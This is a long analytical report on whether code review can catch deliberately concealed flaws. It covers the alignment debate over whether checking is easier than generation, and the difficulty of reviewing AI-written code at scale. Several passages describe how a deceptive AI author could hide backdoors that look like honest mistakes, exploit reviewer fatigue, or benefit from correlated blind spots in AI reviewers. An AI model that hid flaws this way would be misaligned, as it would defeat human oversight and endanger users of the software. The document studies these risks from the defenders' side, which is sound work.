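The specification is the obvious place to hide a flaw. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from algebra, the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. An AI system that translates mathematics into formal statements got the claim right except that it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim becomes provable. An attacker could deliberately do the same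 to a program's specification, and it would look like a mistake.

A formal model can also differ from the real program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. Tolmach and Klaus write that this model passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* likewise reports that proofs about a blockchain feature could miss bugs where the code had diverged from the proved model. Proving properties of the compiled program avoids the need for a separate model of it, and also means that nobody has to trust the compiler.

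An attacker would probably hide a flaw in code that nobody has proved anything about. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing it would not know the code was verified, and let the agent run about 105 million fuzzing attempts. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, about which nobody had proved a theorem. It also found a memory error in the supporting code that all Lean programs rely on.

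Proof tools are not built to withstand a hostile author either. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people who work on such tools, explains that an author using ACL2 can mark a piece of code as trusted and then prove that 1 + 1 = 3. For Agda, another proof tool, the essay counts 74 closed and 9 open reports of bugs that let someone prove a falsehood. Such flaws are much harder to use than a misleading comment, and developers can fix them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions comparator, a tool that is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

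Keles wants people to say which properties of a piece of software they have verified, rather than call it "formally verified." For a reviewer, this means reading the specification and the proof's assumptions as suspiciously as code. Both are usually far shorter than the program, and the reviewer can write them before seeing any proof, which leaves a dishonest author much less room to hide a flaw.

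### Refusing code that is not plainly correct

Under all these measures, reviewers can reject a patch simply because they are unconvinced by it, without finding the flaw. MISRA C, a set of rules for writing C in cars and other critical systems, also puts the burden of convincing others on the author. According to a paper that Wheeler quotes, a programmer may use one of the riskier constructions only if it is necessary and safe, and if a colleague "can easily and quickly be convinced" of both.

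This policy would have stopped several of the attacks, because code written to do a particular wrong thing while looking right usually has something odd in it, such as the pointless check in the 2003 Linux code. Meacham's program edited an image as text, and a reviewer could have insisted on a redaction tool that writes a fresh value for every pixel. Collin's new condition for adding test files to xz follows the same policy. Under a similar rule, ETHcode's reviewers would have refused the new package until one of them had read it.

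Asking for evidence that code is safe works less well when the flawed code looks plainly correct, as it did in the `put_device` and GnuPG patches. A reviewer would have had to ask for evidence that the `put_device` call could not free memory still in use, or that the number erased in the GnuPG patch was not needed again. Knowing to ask for this takes much of the knowledge required to find the flaw.

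The policy also takes up honest contributors' time. Suppose one patch in 1,000 is hostile and a strict rule turns away one honest patch in 20 (both numbers are invented). The project would refuse about 50 honest patches for every hostile one it had a chance to stop. Most of those contributors could rewrite their patches and try again, so the project would not lose all of them, but some volunteers would give up.

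Les Hatton applied an older version of the MISRA rules to real code and found far too few real faults among the violations. In the paper that Wheeler quotes, defenders of the rules reply that the rules exist to prevent errors, and that people who want to prevent errors should accept false alarms.

Some of the drawbacks shrink over time. Programmers often resent having a tool rearrange their code, and a good formatting tool is hard to write, but one survey that Wheeler cites found that 70% of Go code already had the layout that Go's own formatter produces. Other drawbacks are permanent. AddressSanitizer roughly halves a program's speed, which is acceptable in tests but often not in daily use. A project that refuses anything hard to explain also gives up some features. If Collin had declined the ifunc patches, xz would have computed its checksums slightly more slowly, and the attacker would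 have needed another way to insert this backdoor.

Proof is the hardest to extend because it requires an exact statement of what the software should do. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose requirements an engineer can state precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, since there is no formula for a good seat.

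## Do these cases refute the claim that checking is easier than writing?

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to do work that people could not do themselves, with people judging the results. The plan depends on checking being easier than writing, even when the author is more capable than the checker. Hidden flaws in code are a hard test of that claim, because their authors wanted the checker to miss them.

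### What defenders of the claim say

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, stated the claim as "evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). If this holds for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, people can let AI systems produce most of that research, discard whatever they cannot judge, and use their judgments to train the systems further. Leike also wants to give the people judging the work AI assistants, so that they can keep up as it gets harder.

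Leike's examples come from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Football fans can tell who is winning though they could not play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Leike also cites figures from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours reading it, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it.

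The conference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Assuming a 25% acceptance rate, two committees choosing papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they both missed the same mistake.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He included the claim in a list of disagreements that he said he was mostly stating without argument.

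Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers many years to write, though anyone can quickly check that it works. But a working website can still have a backdoor. The backdoored xz release also worked when packagers checked it.

Leike allowed for exceptions from the start. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a signature is genuine. He warned that work designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate, such as training code in which a malicious author secretly controls the random numbers. He added that if reviewers cannot safely run a piece of code, they might find it easier to rewrite it than to find a hidden flaw.

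Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) than he was before, but he notes that researchers can still read and understand what their models produce. He says that supervising work people can no longer follow is an unsolved problem. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

Leike thinks people need only a system about as good as human experts at alignment research, so they don't have to supervise a superintelligence directly. Experts can follow work at their own level. Human code review is a closer comparison for that plan than for supervising a far more capable system, because authors and reviewers had broadly similar skills.

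### What critics say

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the computer science argument that checking is easier than writing. He points out that the argument relies on a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition, so it applies only where checking is easy. He also gives an example where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

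A commenter on his post gives the example of multiplying two large primes. The multiplication is easy, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author also supplies the primes, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime, which computers do quickly. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on what the reviewer can make the author supply.

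Another commenter objects that a reviewer can refuse any program that does not obviously stop. The reply in the thread is that the difficulty comes from an adversary, who would search for a program that seems to obviously stop but does not.

Wentworth later wrote, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), that he and Christiano differ mainly on how easy checking is. He thinks most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he would not notice without research, so their makers have little reason to improve them. He expects the same problem with alignment work that people hand to AI, because they don't know what to look for. A commenter on the post extends this to software, arguing that someone who gets a large piece of C code from a contractor cannot, in practice, verify that it has no security holes.

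A different reader replied that Wentworth was comparing writing something simple with checking anything that anyone might submit, whereas Christiano compares writing and checking work of the same complexity. Even at the same complexity, checking can be easier than writing and still be too hard. For example, a shopper who cannot find the faults in a refrigerator could not build a better one either.

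Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection is about guarantees. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people cannot foresee all the consequences of a smarter system's output, and that such a system can choose output that deceives them. He adds that nobody could guarantee that a plan is safe if it came from "an unaligned human as smart as yourself and trying to fool you". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he still fears there will not be enough time to learn from failures, while Leike expects to improve safeguards step by step as models improve.

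Checking can also fail when nobody means to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if training rewards work that human judges approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones those judges are worst at noticing. An attacker gets the same result deliberately by choosing the kind of bug that reviewers most often miss. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* also begins with the problem of evaluating systems that are not hostile.

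### Confirming, finding and certifying

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "checking" for three different tasks.

Confirming a flaw means testing one specific example, such as a claim that a particular line gives a program root access when it passes certain options. The reviewer can often do this by running the program. Finding a flaw also takes only one example, but the reviewer has to search for it.

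Certifying code means establishing that it has no flaw, so the reviewer has to rule out every kind of harm from every input. One harmful input is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but a flaw may remain even after a million inputs cause no harm.

The University of Waterloo's *W13 Review* slides show why testing cannot do this. Their example program runs a piece of code only if the hash of its input equals 10. (A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random.) If the hash is 64 bits long, random tests would need about 18 billion billion attempts on average to reach that code, which would take about 585,000 years at a million attempts a second.

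A person reading the program would see the odd condition immediately and could ask what it was for. But some flaws don't need such a condition. Åkesson's warhead program, for instance, misread its data on every run.

Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a program has a given property of behaviour. Reviewers don't need such a method, because they can limit themselves to programs they understand or ask for a proof. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of the theorem both for discovering true statements about a program and for checking statements that somebody supplies. It also shows that discovery is harder in a precise sense. This result supports separating finding from confirming and helps explain why a reviewer gains so much when the author has to supply the argument.

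The table sorts the main cases by task:

| Case | Confirming a flaw someone points out | Finding a flaw unaided | Certifying that there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underhanded-code contests | Usually quick, but Horn misidentified at least one trick | Judges missed some; no rate | Not attempted |
| Rice voting machines | Not measured | Each pair of warned students found about 80% | Not attempted |
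| Online experiments | Not measured | 3% to 65% of reviewers without a warning | Not attempted |
| Minnesota patches | The researchers and a developer disagreed about one flaw | Maintainers rejected all three, not always because of the planted flaw | Developers reread 435 accepted commits and judged 349 correct |
| ETHcode | Easy, since the package's code was unreadable | A person and an AI tool both missed it | Not attempted |
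| xz backdoor | Debian acted on Freund's report the same day | Packagers missed it; Freund found it by measuring a running program | Collin reread all of Jia Tan's code after the attack |
| Juniper's random numbers | Outsiders cannot tell from the constant whether a matching secret exists | An internal review found it after more than three years | A laboratory certified the software without noticing that one generator never ran |
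| 123 verified libraries | Not measured | Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed | Proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes |

Most of the evidence concerns finding hidden vulnerabilities. The cases mostly support the claim that checking is easier than writing when checking means confirming a vulnerability that somebody has already pointed out. A commenter in Wentworth's 2022 thread relied on this. He had looked at some Underhanded C Contest results and thought a layperson could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they were pointed out. He asked for an attack that is hard to recognise even then.

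The record has a few partial examples. Recognising the GnuPG flaw takes some knowledge of digital signatures. The commenter would settle a dispute like the one over the Minnesota patch by carrying out the attack, but apparently neither side did. Only someone who held the secret number matching Juniper's constant could have attacked the software as shipped.

These examples show that confirming a flaw can take expertise or secret information, but not that it is usually hard. Someone replied to the commenter that nobody would recognise a flaw that was nearly impossible to confirm, so the lack of known examples means little. He suggested looking for milder cases instead, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm.

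Reviewers have done worst at certifying code, most clearly when a laboratory approved Juniper's software. Rereading the university's patches and Jia Tan's code was sensible, but it was still a search for flaws, and finding no more of them only makes remaining flaws less likely.

How much review lowers the chance that an accepted patch hides a flaw depends on the catch rate. Suppose 1% of the patches from a source hide a flaw (an invented share), and reviewers catch 56.6% of these and never reject a good patch. Of every 100 patches, they pass 99 good ones and, on average, 0.434 bad ones. The chance that a patch they pass hides a flaw is 0.434 ÷ 99.434, or about 0.44%. Lowering that chance to one in 10,000 would take a catch rate of about 99%.

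### The argument from the cases

Someone who thinks that the record refutes the claim could argue as follows:

1. Skilled people have hidden serious flaws in innocent-looking code.
2. Skilled reviewers have missed some of them.
3. A more capable author would hide flaws better.
4. So review cannot secure code from a more capable author.

The contests show that skilled people can hide serious flaws, at least when they write the whole program. The evidence is weaker for changes to someone else's code. Of the four flaws the Minnesota researchers tried to plant in Linux, one did not work and a developer disputes another. ETHcode's attacker got a disguised change past reviewers, but several other attackers bypassed review.

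Reviewers certainly missed some flaws, but that is compatible with almost any catch rate. Many of those who missed flaws had no warning, and some lacked knowledge that a specialist would have. The students at Rice, who knew that somebody had rigged the code, missed only one hack between them.

A more capable author could plausibly hide flaws better by considering more hiding places and testing a patch with more tools before submitting it. But none of the cases tests this, because nobody compared authors of very different ability. The author also faces limits, since a 55-line program has few places for a flaw that is both useful and easy to explain. Reviewers can have better tools too, so the author's advantage over the whole review process matters more than the author's ability alone.

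Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion requires two more assumptions. The first is that reviewers can only read what they receive and then accept or reject it. The second is that missing even one flaw is unacceptable.

Whether one miss is too many depends on the work. Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that could not be reversed if they went wrong, and he is right to ask for more than a good chance of catching a flaw in those. The commenter who defended checking thinks a "meaningful probability of being caught" is enough for handing work to AI. That seems reasonable for ordinary software, which people can repair, but it would not be enough for code that could disable the reviewers' own safeguards.

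### Can reviewers change the odds?

Defenders of the claim can reject the assumption that reviewers only read and decide. Reviewers can also refuse code that is not plainly correct, or ask for a proof. Leike gives the example of an AI whose code relies on its "intuition" that some number is prime. An assistant can point out that there is no evidence for this, and people can throw the code away whether or not the number is prime.

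Refusing to approve code works when reviewers know they do not understand it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post distinguishes such code from code that reviewers wrongly feel sure about, and thinks a good reviewer rarely makes that mistake. There is reason to doubt this, since even Craver could not see the trick in Andriole's short, readable program.

A machine-checked proof avoids this problem for the properties it covers. But as Leike acknowledges, people who refuse unproven code will sometimes reject correct code because its author cannot show that it is correct, and use something slower instead.

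Another reply is that an author who gets caught may lose access, which is a serious threat to someone who has spent years earning trust, as Jia Tan did.

The threat of expulsion is weaker when the flaw looks like a mistake, because a project cannot expel everyone who submits a bad patch. At the University of Minnesota group's error rate of about 15%, expelling authors for their first mistake would remove an honest author after about seven patches on average, if reviewers noticed every error.

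A project can instead reread everything else from the same author without accusing anyone. But rereading the university's patches took about 95 developers, so a project could not do this after every bug.

Reviewers can also put in more hours than the author, for example by adding a second team, which helped at Rice. But the author can concentrate on one part of a program. If the program has 50 parts, a flaw in any of them would serve the author's purpose, and the author spends 100 hours hiding a flaw in one, reviewers would need 5,000 hours to give every part the same attention. More hours also do not help reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge, as with the GnuPG patch.

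Reviewers can offset some of this disadvantage. A rule or tool they build once works on every later patch, and the author has to get past all of them. They can also use helpers that point to suspected flaws, because confirming a suspicion usually takes little effort. Leike's approach in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* is based on this. One language model writes the code, another points out possible bugs, and a person checks them. In an early experiment that used summaries of text instead of code, people with such help noticed about 50% more flaws.

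When an assistant points out a bug, the reviewer only has to confirm it, but this does not guarantee that there are no others. A reader of Wentworth's 2022 post objected that an assistant that keeps pointing out real problems is useful, but people also need to know whether to believe it when it reports none. Leike accepts that an assistant may not find every bug.

Leike proposes measuring how much checking finds. Researchers would make a deliberately flawed copy of each piece of ordinary work and show each evaluator one version at random. The evaluators, with or without help, would try to say whether they had the flawed one. Because some would see the original, the trial would also measure how often they object to good work, which the online code-review experiments did not. The result would still depend on how well the researchers hid the flaws, and Leike conceded in the same talk that people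 may plant flaws that are not hard to find.

### What is left of the claim

For some of the contest programs, checking probably takes more effort than writing an equivalent program without the flaw. A competent C programmer could write an honest redaction program like Meacham's 55-line one within hours, but might read his for much longer without seeing the leak. Leike's suggestion that rewriting could be easier than finding a hidden flaw fits this case well.

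Writing a new program is not a complete answer either, because honest programmers make mistakes. It is also impossible when people need work they could not produce themselves, the situation that most interests Leike and Christiano. The contests are therefore a clear counterexample for small programs the reviewer could have written, but weaker evidence about work beyond the reviewer's ability.

The cases do not refute Leike's version of the claim, because he left room for work designed to deceive. They count against Christiano's version, which covers "virtually every domain", if he meant it to include certifying a stranger's code by reading it. They support the claim when the reviewer is confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out, and often when the reviewer is judging whether a program does its ordinary job. They support it for finding a concealed flaw only under favourable conditions,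 such as a clear warning, relevant knowledge and a small program.

The cases don't show whether those conditions can hold against a much more capable author, because none of them involved such an author facing reviewers who were free to refuse unclear code, demand proofs and use the best available tools.

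## How far does the human record carry over to code written by AI?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The 80% covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20%. Company leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. An earlier outside estimate, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, put the company-wide average nearer 50%, with only a minority of teams at 90%.

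Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his statement and a survey by the company Sonar, in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The 100% in some headlines describes individuals, such as Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

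As far as anyone knows, people wrote the code in the earlier cases. AI authors differ from human ones in several ways, some of which help the reviewer.

### Skill and volume

AI authors are becoming more skilled relative to their reviewers. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On narrow tasks with a clear goal, Claude is well ahead. In one regular test, the model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, averaged a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But writing fast code is a different skill from hiding flaws, and reviewers can use a model of similar ability.

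The volume of code gives the author a clearer advantage over the reviewer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read those lines. If their hours had stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the time. The company says that human review has become a bottleneck. The pressure on reviewers extends well beyond Anthropic. GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

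Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events from 718 firms to measure how AI tools affect code review, comparing firms that adopted the tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. So reviewers are spending more effort on each change while the number of changes grows.

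In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from AI agents. Only 7% reviewed changes with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other changes, and 57% paid more attention to whether such changes were needlessly large or complex. Checking for size and complexity is a sensible response to careless AI code, but it would do little against a patch like the Minnesota researchers', which changed fewer than five lines.

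*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests (proposed changes) written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. But in projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. By the paper's counts, at least one person reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

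Among reviewed changes, 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones had human reviewers but no AI reviewer. About a third of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent or commands to other automated tools, compared with 6% on human-written changes. Some of the remaining comments were as short as "thanks". However, a programmer who runs an agent may read its code before submitting it, which GitHub doesn't record.

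Attention also fades within a single session. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

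Anthropic was testing its own product, and approving a command is a quicker decision than reviewing a patch. Still, the testers' task resembles that of a maintainer near the end of a long review queue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude writes for them, so they evidently do object when they have fewer and larger decisions to make.

Reviewers may also remember less about code that AI wrote. Jiri Slaby stopped the Minnesota console patch because he remembered an earlier mistake in the same code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody at Anthropic keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, about 90% of which Claude writes. Such a team can store records of old mistakes where its tools will find them, but it has fewer people who would recognise a repeated mistake unprompted.

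### Being caught, and building a reputation

Unlike an employee who plants a flaw, an AI model has no job to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but whether the threat of this would deter the model depends on what, if anything, it is trying to achieve. Withdrawing the model would also be expensive for a company that relies on it to write four-fifths of its code, so the company is unlikely to do so over one suspicious bug.

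If a flaw were proven deliberate, every copy of the model would come under suspicion at once. About 95 developers reread some 435 patches from the University of Minnesota. A company that lost confidence in a model would have to reread most of its recent code, or have another system do so. The consequences of being caught therefore favour a deceptive AI author as long as its flaws look like mistakes, but weigh heavily against it once one looks deliberate.

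Some security practitioners avoid the question of blame by trusting nobody. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes a meeting of software companies where one participant's firm assumed that any commit might be malicious, and others agreed with the policy. The policy applies unchanged to an AI author, though it takes just as much of reviewers' time.

The source of code is mostly easier to trace when an AI wrote it, at least inside a company. Nobody knows who Jia Tan was, but a company that runs a model can know which version wrote a line and what instructions it had, and can keep a record of every step it took. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, writes that the company logs every automated approval and every message between agents, and treats agents as "a new type of insider threat" (Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*). But in the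 survey of developers above, only 41 of 203 reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

Open-source maintainers have less information to judge by. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), their projects generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Honest contributors will comply, but someone who uses a model to write a concealed flaw can submit it under a new name, as the ETHcode attacker did.

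An AI author has an advantage in reputation because a model can build one much faster than a person can. Jia Tan spent two years sending sound patches to one project. A widely used model produces that much sound code in very little time, and reviewers who come to trust it tend to trust all its copies.

The Claude Code team is an example of this trust leading to less reading. Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims to spend as little time on human review as it can without increasing the number of incidents or reverted (undone) changes. By that measure the policy is working. According to paddo (2026) in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the team's merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%.

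Tracking reverts and incidents is a reasonable way to decide how much code to read when flaws are accidental, because most serious mistakes eventually break something. A concealed flaw breaks nothing until someone exploits it, so a team could cut the reading that would have found it without seeing reverts or incidents rise. The policy therefore needs a second safeguard. Clinton describes two at Anthropic, where humans review regulated or critical code and also check a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

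### Many copies of one author

Copies of a model have the same habits, which could help reviewers. If they discover one way a model hides flaws, they can search for it in everything else the model wrote. With a human attacker, the same search covers only one person's work.

The same habits are a problem when one copy of a model reviews another's code, which is now common. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

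The developer who writes as paddo logged 51 cases in which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. In 29 of them (57%), the second model found a serious bug. These are one person's logs, and paddo may have sought a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. Claude might also have found some of the bugs on a second look. Still, the rate is high for code that had already passed a review.

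Having a different model review AI-written code does not make the review fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is larger between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

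Forecasting is not code review, but the figures help show what is at stake. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses have correlation *r*. Then

share that both miss = 0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

| Correlation between misses | Share of flaws both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.2 (typical of human forecasters) | 7% |
| 0.77 (the three AI models) | 16% |

At the highest correlation, adding the second reviewer reduces misses only from 20% to 16%. An author who knew the first reviewer's weaknesses would also know most of the second's.

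Clinton argues that Anthropic's AI reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow task. Different tasks probably do make them notice different things, much as an instruction to look for security problems changed what human reviewers noticed in Braz's experiments. But instructions cannot supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

### Running the author again

Reviewers can have an AI author do the same job again from the beginning, which was impossible with Jia Tan. A fresh copy has no memory of the first attempt unless somebody gives it one. Reviewers can also give the job to another company's model and compare the results. These options help the reviewer and have no real equivalent in the human record.

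Reading extra versions of a model's code is a poor way to find hidden flaws. Suppose a model hides a flaw in one run out of 100 (an invented rate). Reviewers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance that at least one contained a hidden flaw. If they caught 19.4% of such flaws, the catch rate for accidental concurrency bugs in Linux, they would have to read about 1,540 runs for a 95% chance of catching one.

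Running the versions on the same inputs and looking into any disagreement takes less work. This would have exposed Meacham's redaction program from the 2008 contest, because a second program that wrote a single 0 for each blanked value would have produced a smaller file from the same image. Åkesson's warhead program would also have given different scores from a correct version, even on inputs that weren't crafted to exploit it.

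Comparing versions of a program would leave people many disagreements to work through, because honest versions often differ in harmless ways. The comparison would also miss a secret password or a use-after-free unless one of the inputs happened to trigger it. If one model put the same flaw into every version, the versions would match, which is a reason to have a different model or a person write at least one of them.

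### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can review a change many times, are cheap enough to run on everything, and are already good at finding accidental flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which several agents look for bugs in a proposed change and others check their findings, for about $15 to $25 per change. Anthropic runs it on nearly every change to its own code, and the share of changes that get substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A person still approves the changes. According to InfoQ, one change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, which few human reviewers would tolerate.

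Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had already missed all of these bugs, so the figure measures what the automated reviewer would have added to human review rather than its catch rate for all bugs.

The same applies to flaws in code that experts have had years to read. Clinton reports that Claude had found and helped fix more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software by February 2026. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to find weaknesses in widely used systems, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic says fixing them now takes longer than finding them.

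Neither count gives a catch rate or the ages of the flaws, so they do not show how long human readers had overlooked them. But when a search finds thousands of apparent mistakes in old code, fixing them may also remove some deliberately hidden flaws, without anyone learning which ones were deliberate.

The command test allows a direct comparison between human testers and Anthropic's automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and this rate did not change with session length. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only 6 that it allowed.

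Those 6 were among the 116 commands that the check missed, so the testers caught about 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the rest. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so adding human review helps less than you would expect from the separate rates. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show how often the check would block a harmless one.

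### Tests with planted flaws

Tests with deliberately planted flaws are more relevant to concealment. *AttackonCTF* (2026) ran four AI-based detectors on flawed hardware designs from a security competition, and they found between 75% and 83% of the planted flaws. The detector that could compare the flawed design directly with the original did best, and *AttackonCTF* raises the question of whether the detectors were analysing security or mostly noticing what had changed. A maintainer reviewing a patch also has the old version, so the figures are more relevant to ordinary review than to an audit of finished code.

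Finding a backdoor in a compiled program, the machine code that people install, is much harder. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into open-source programs such as web servers and compiled them. AI agents then had to say whether each program contained a backdoor and name the function it was in. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The team had made little effort to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled human specialist would spot them relatively easily.

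One of the failures resembles that of Larry McVoy, who looked at the 2003 Linux backdoor and saw nothing wrong. The team had added seven lines to a network program so that it would run any command sent to it in a certain field. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it launched commands, but concluded that this was probably a legitimate feature without checking where the commands came from.

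Models also reported backdoors in clean programs 28% of the time. One model described a detailed attack through a setting that the program handled correctly. Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* are better, but they do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Lily, an automated testing tool from Kokkonis and colleagues that does not use a language model, is a useful comparison. It runs the old and new versions of a program on many inputs and records which requests each makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if the new version makes an unusual combination of requests that the old one did not make on the same input.

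| Detector | What it examined | Planted backdoors found | False alarms on clean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (OpenAI), at its highest setting | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Lily | Commits | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

The rows can't be compared directly, because Lily could check each program against its earlier version and the models could not. The 0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Quesma's benchmark has 33 tasks, only some of which use clean programs, and even 33 clean programs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of almost 9%.

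The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are rare. If one release in 1,000 contained a backdoor (an invented figure), about one alarm in 350 would be real at Gemini's rates, and about one in 53 at Lily's rates for releases. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

Lily would probably have stopped the vsFTPd and PHP backdoors, because both made a program do something it had never done before. It would not detect a vote counter that gives Ann's votes to Anna, because that counter makes the same requests to the operating system as a correct one. Its high scores are for explicit backdoors, and most plausibly deniable flaws are of other kinds.

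*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models also caught most malicious Python packages, which work much like the JavaScript package in the ETHcode attack, but frequently flagged safe ones. The models' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The paper recommends using models to pick out suspicious packages for people to examine.

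A reviewer may reject a malicious change without finding the vulnerability in it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that tests of AI reviewers usually give credit for the rejection either way. The same problem affects the Minnesota patches, which maintainers sometimes rejected for reasons other than the planted bugs.

### Whether to trust the reviewer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which the context surrounding the code changed an AI reviewer's verdict. Human reviewers have the same weakness, as Wheeler's colleague admitted about well-commented code.

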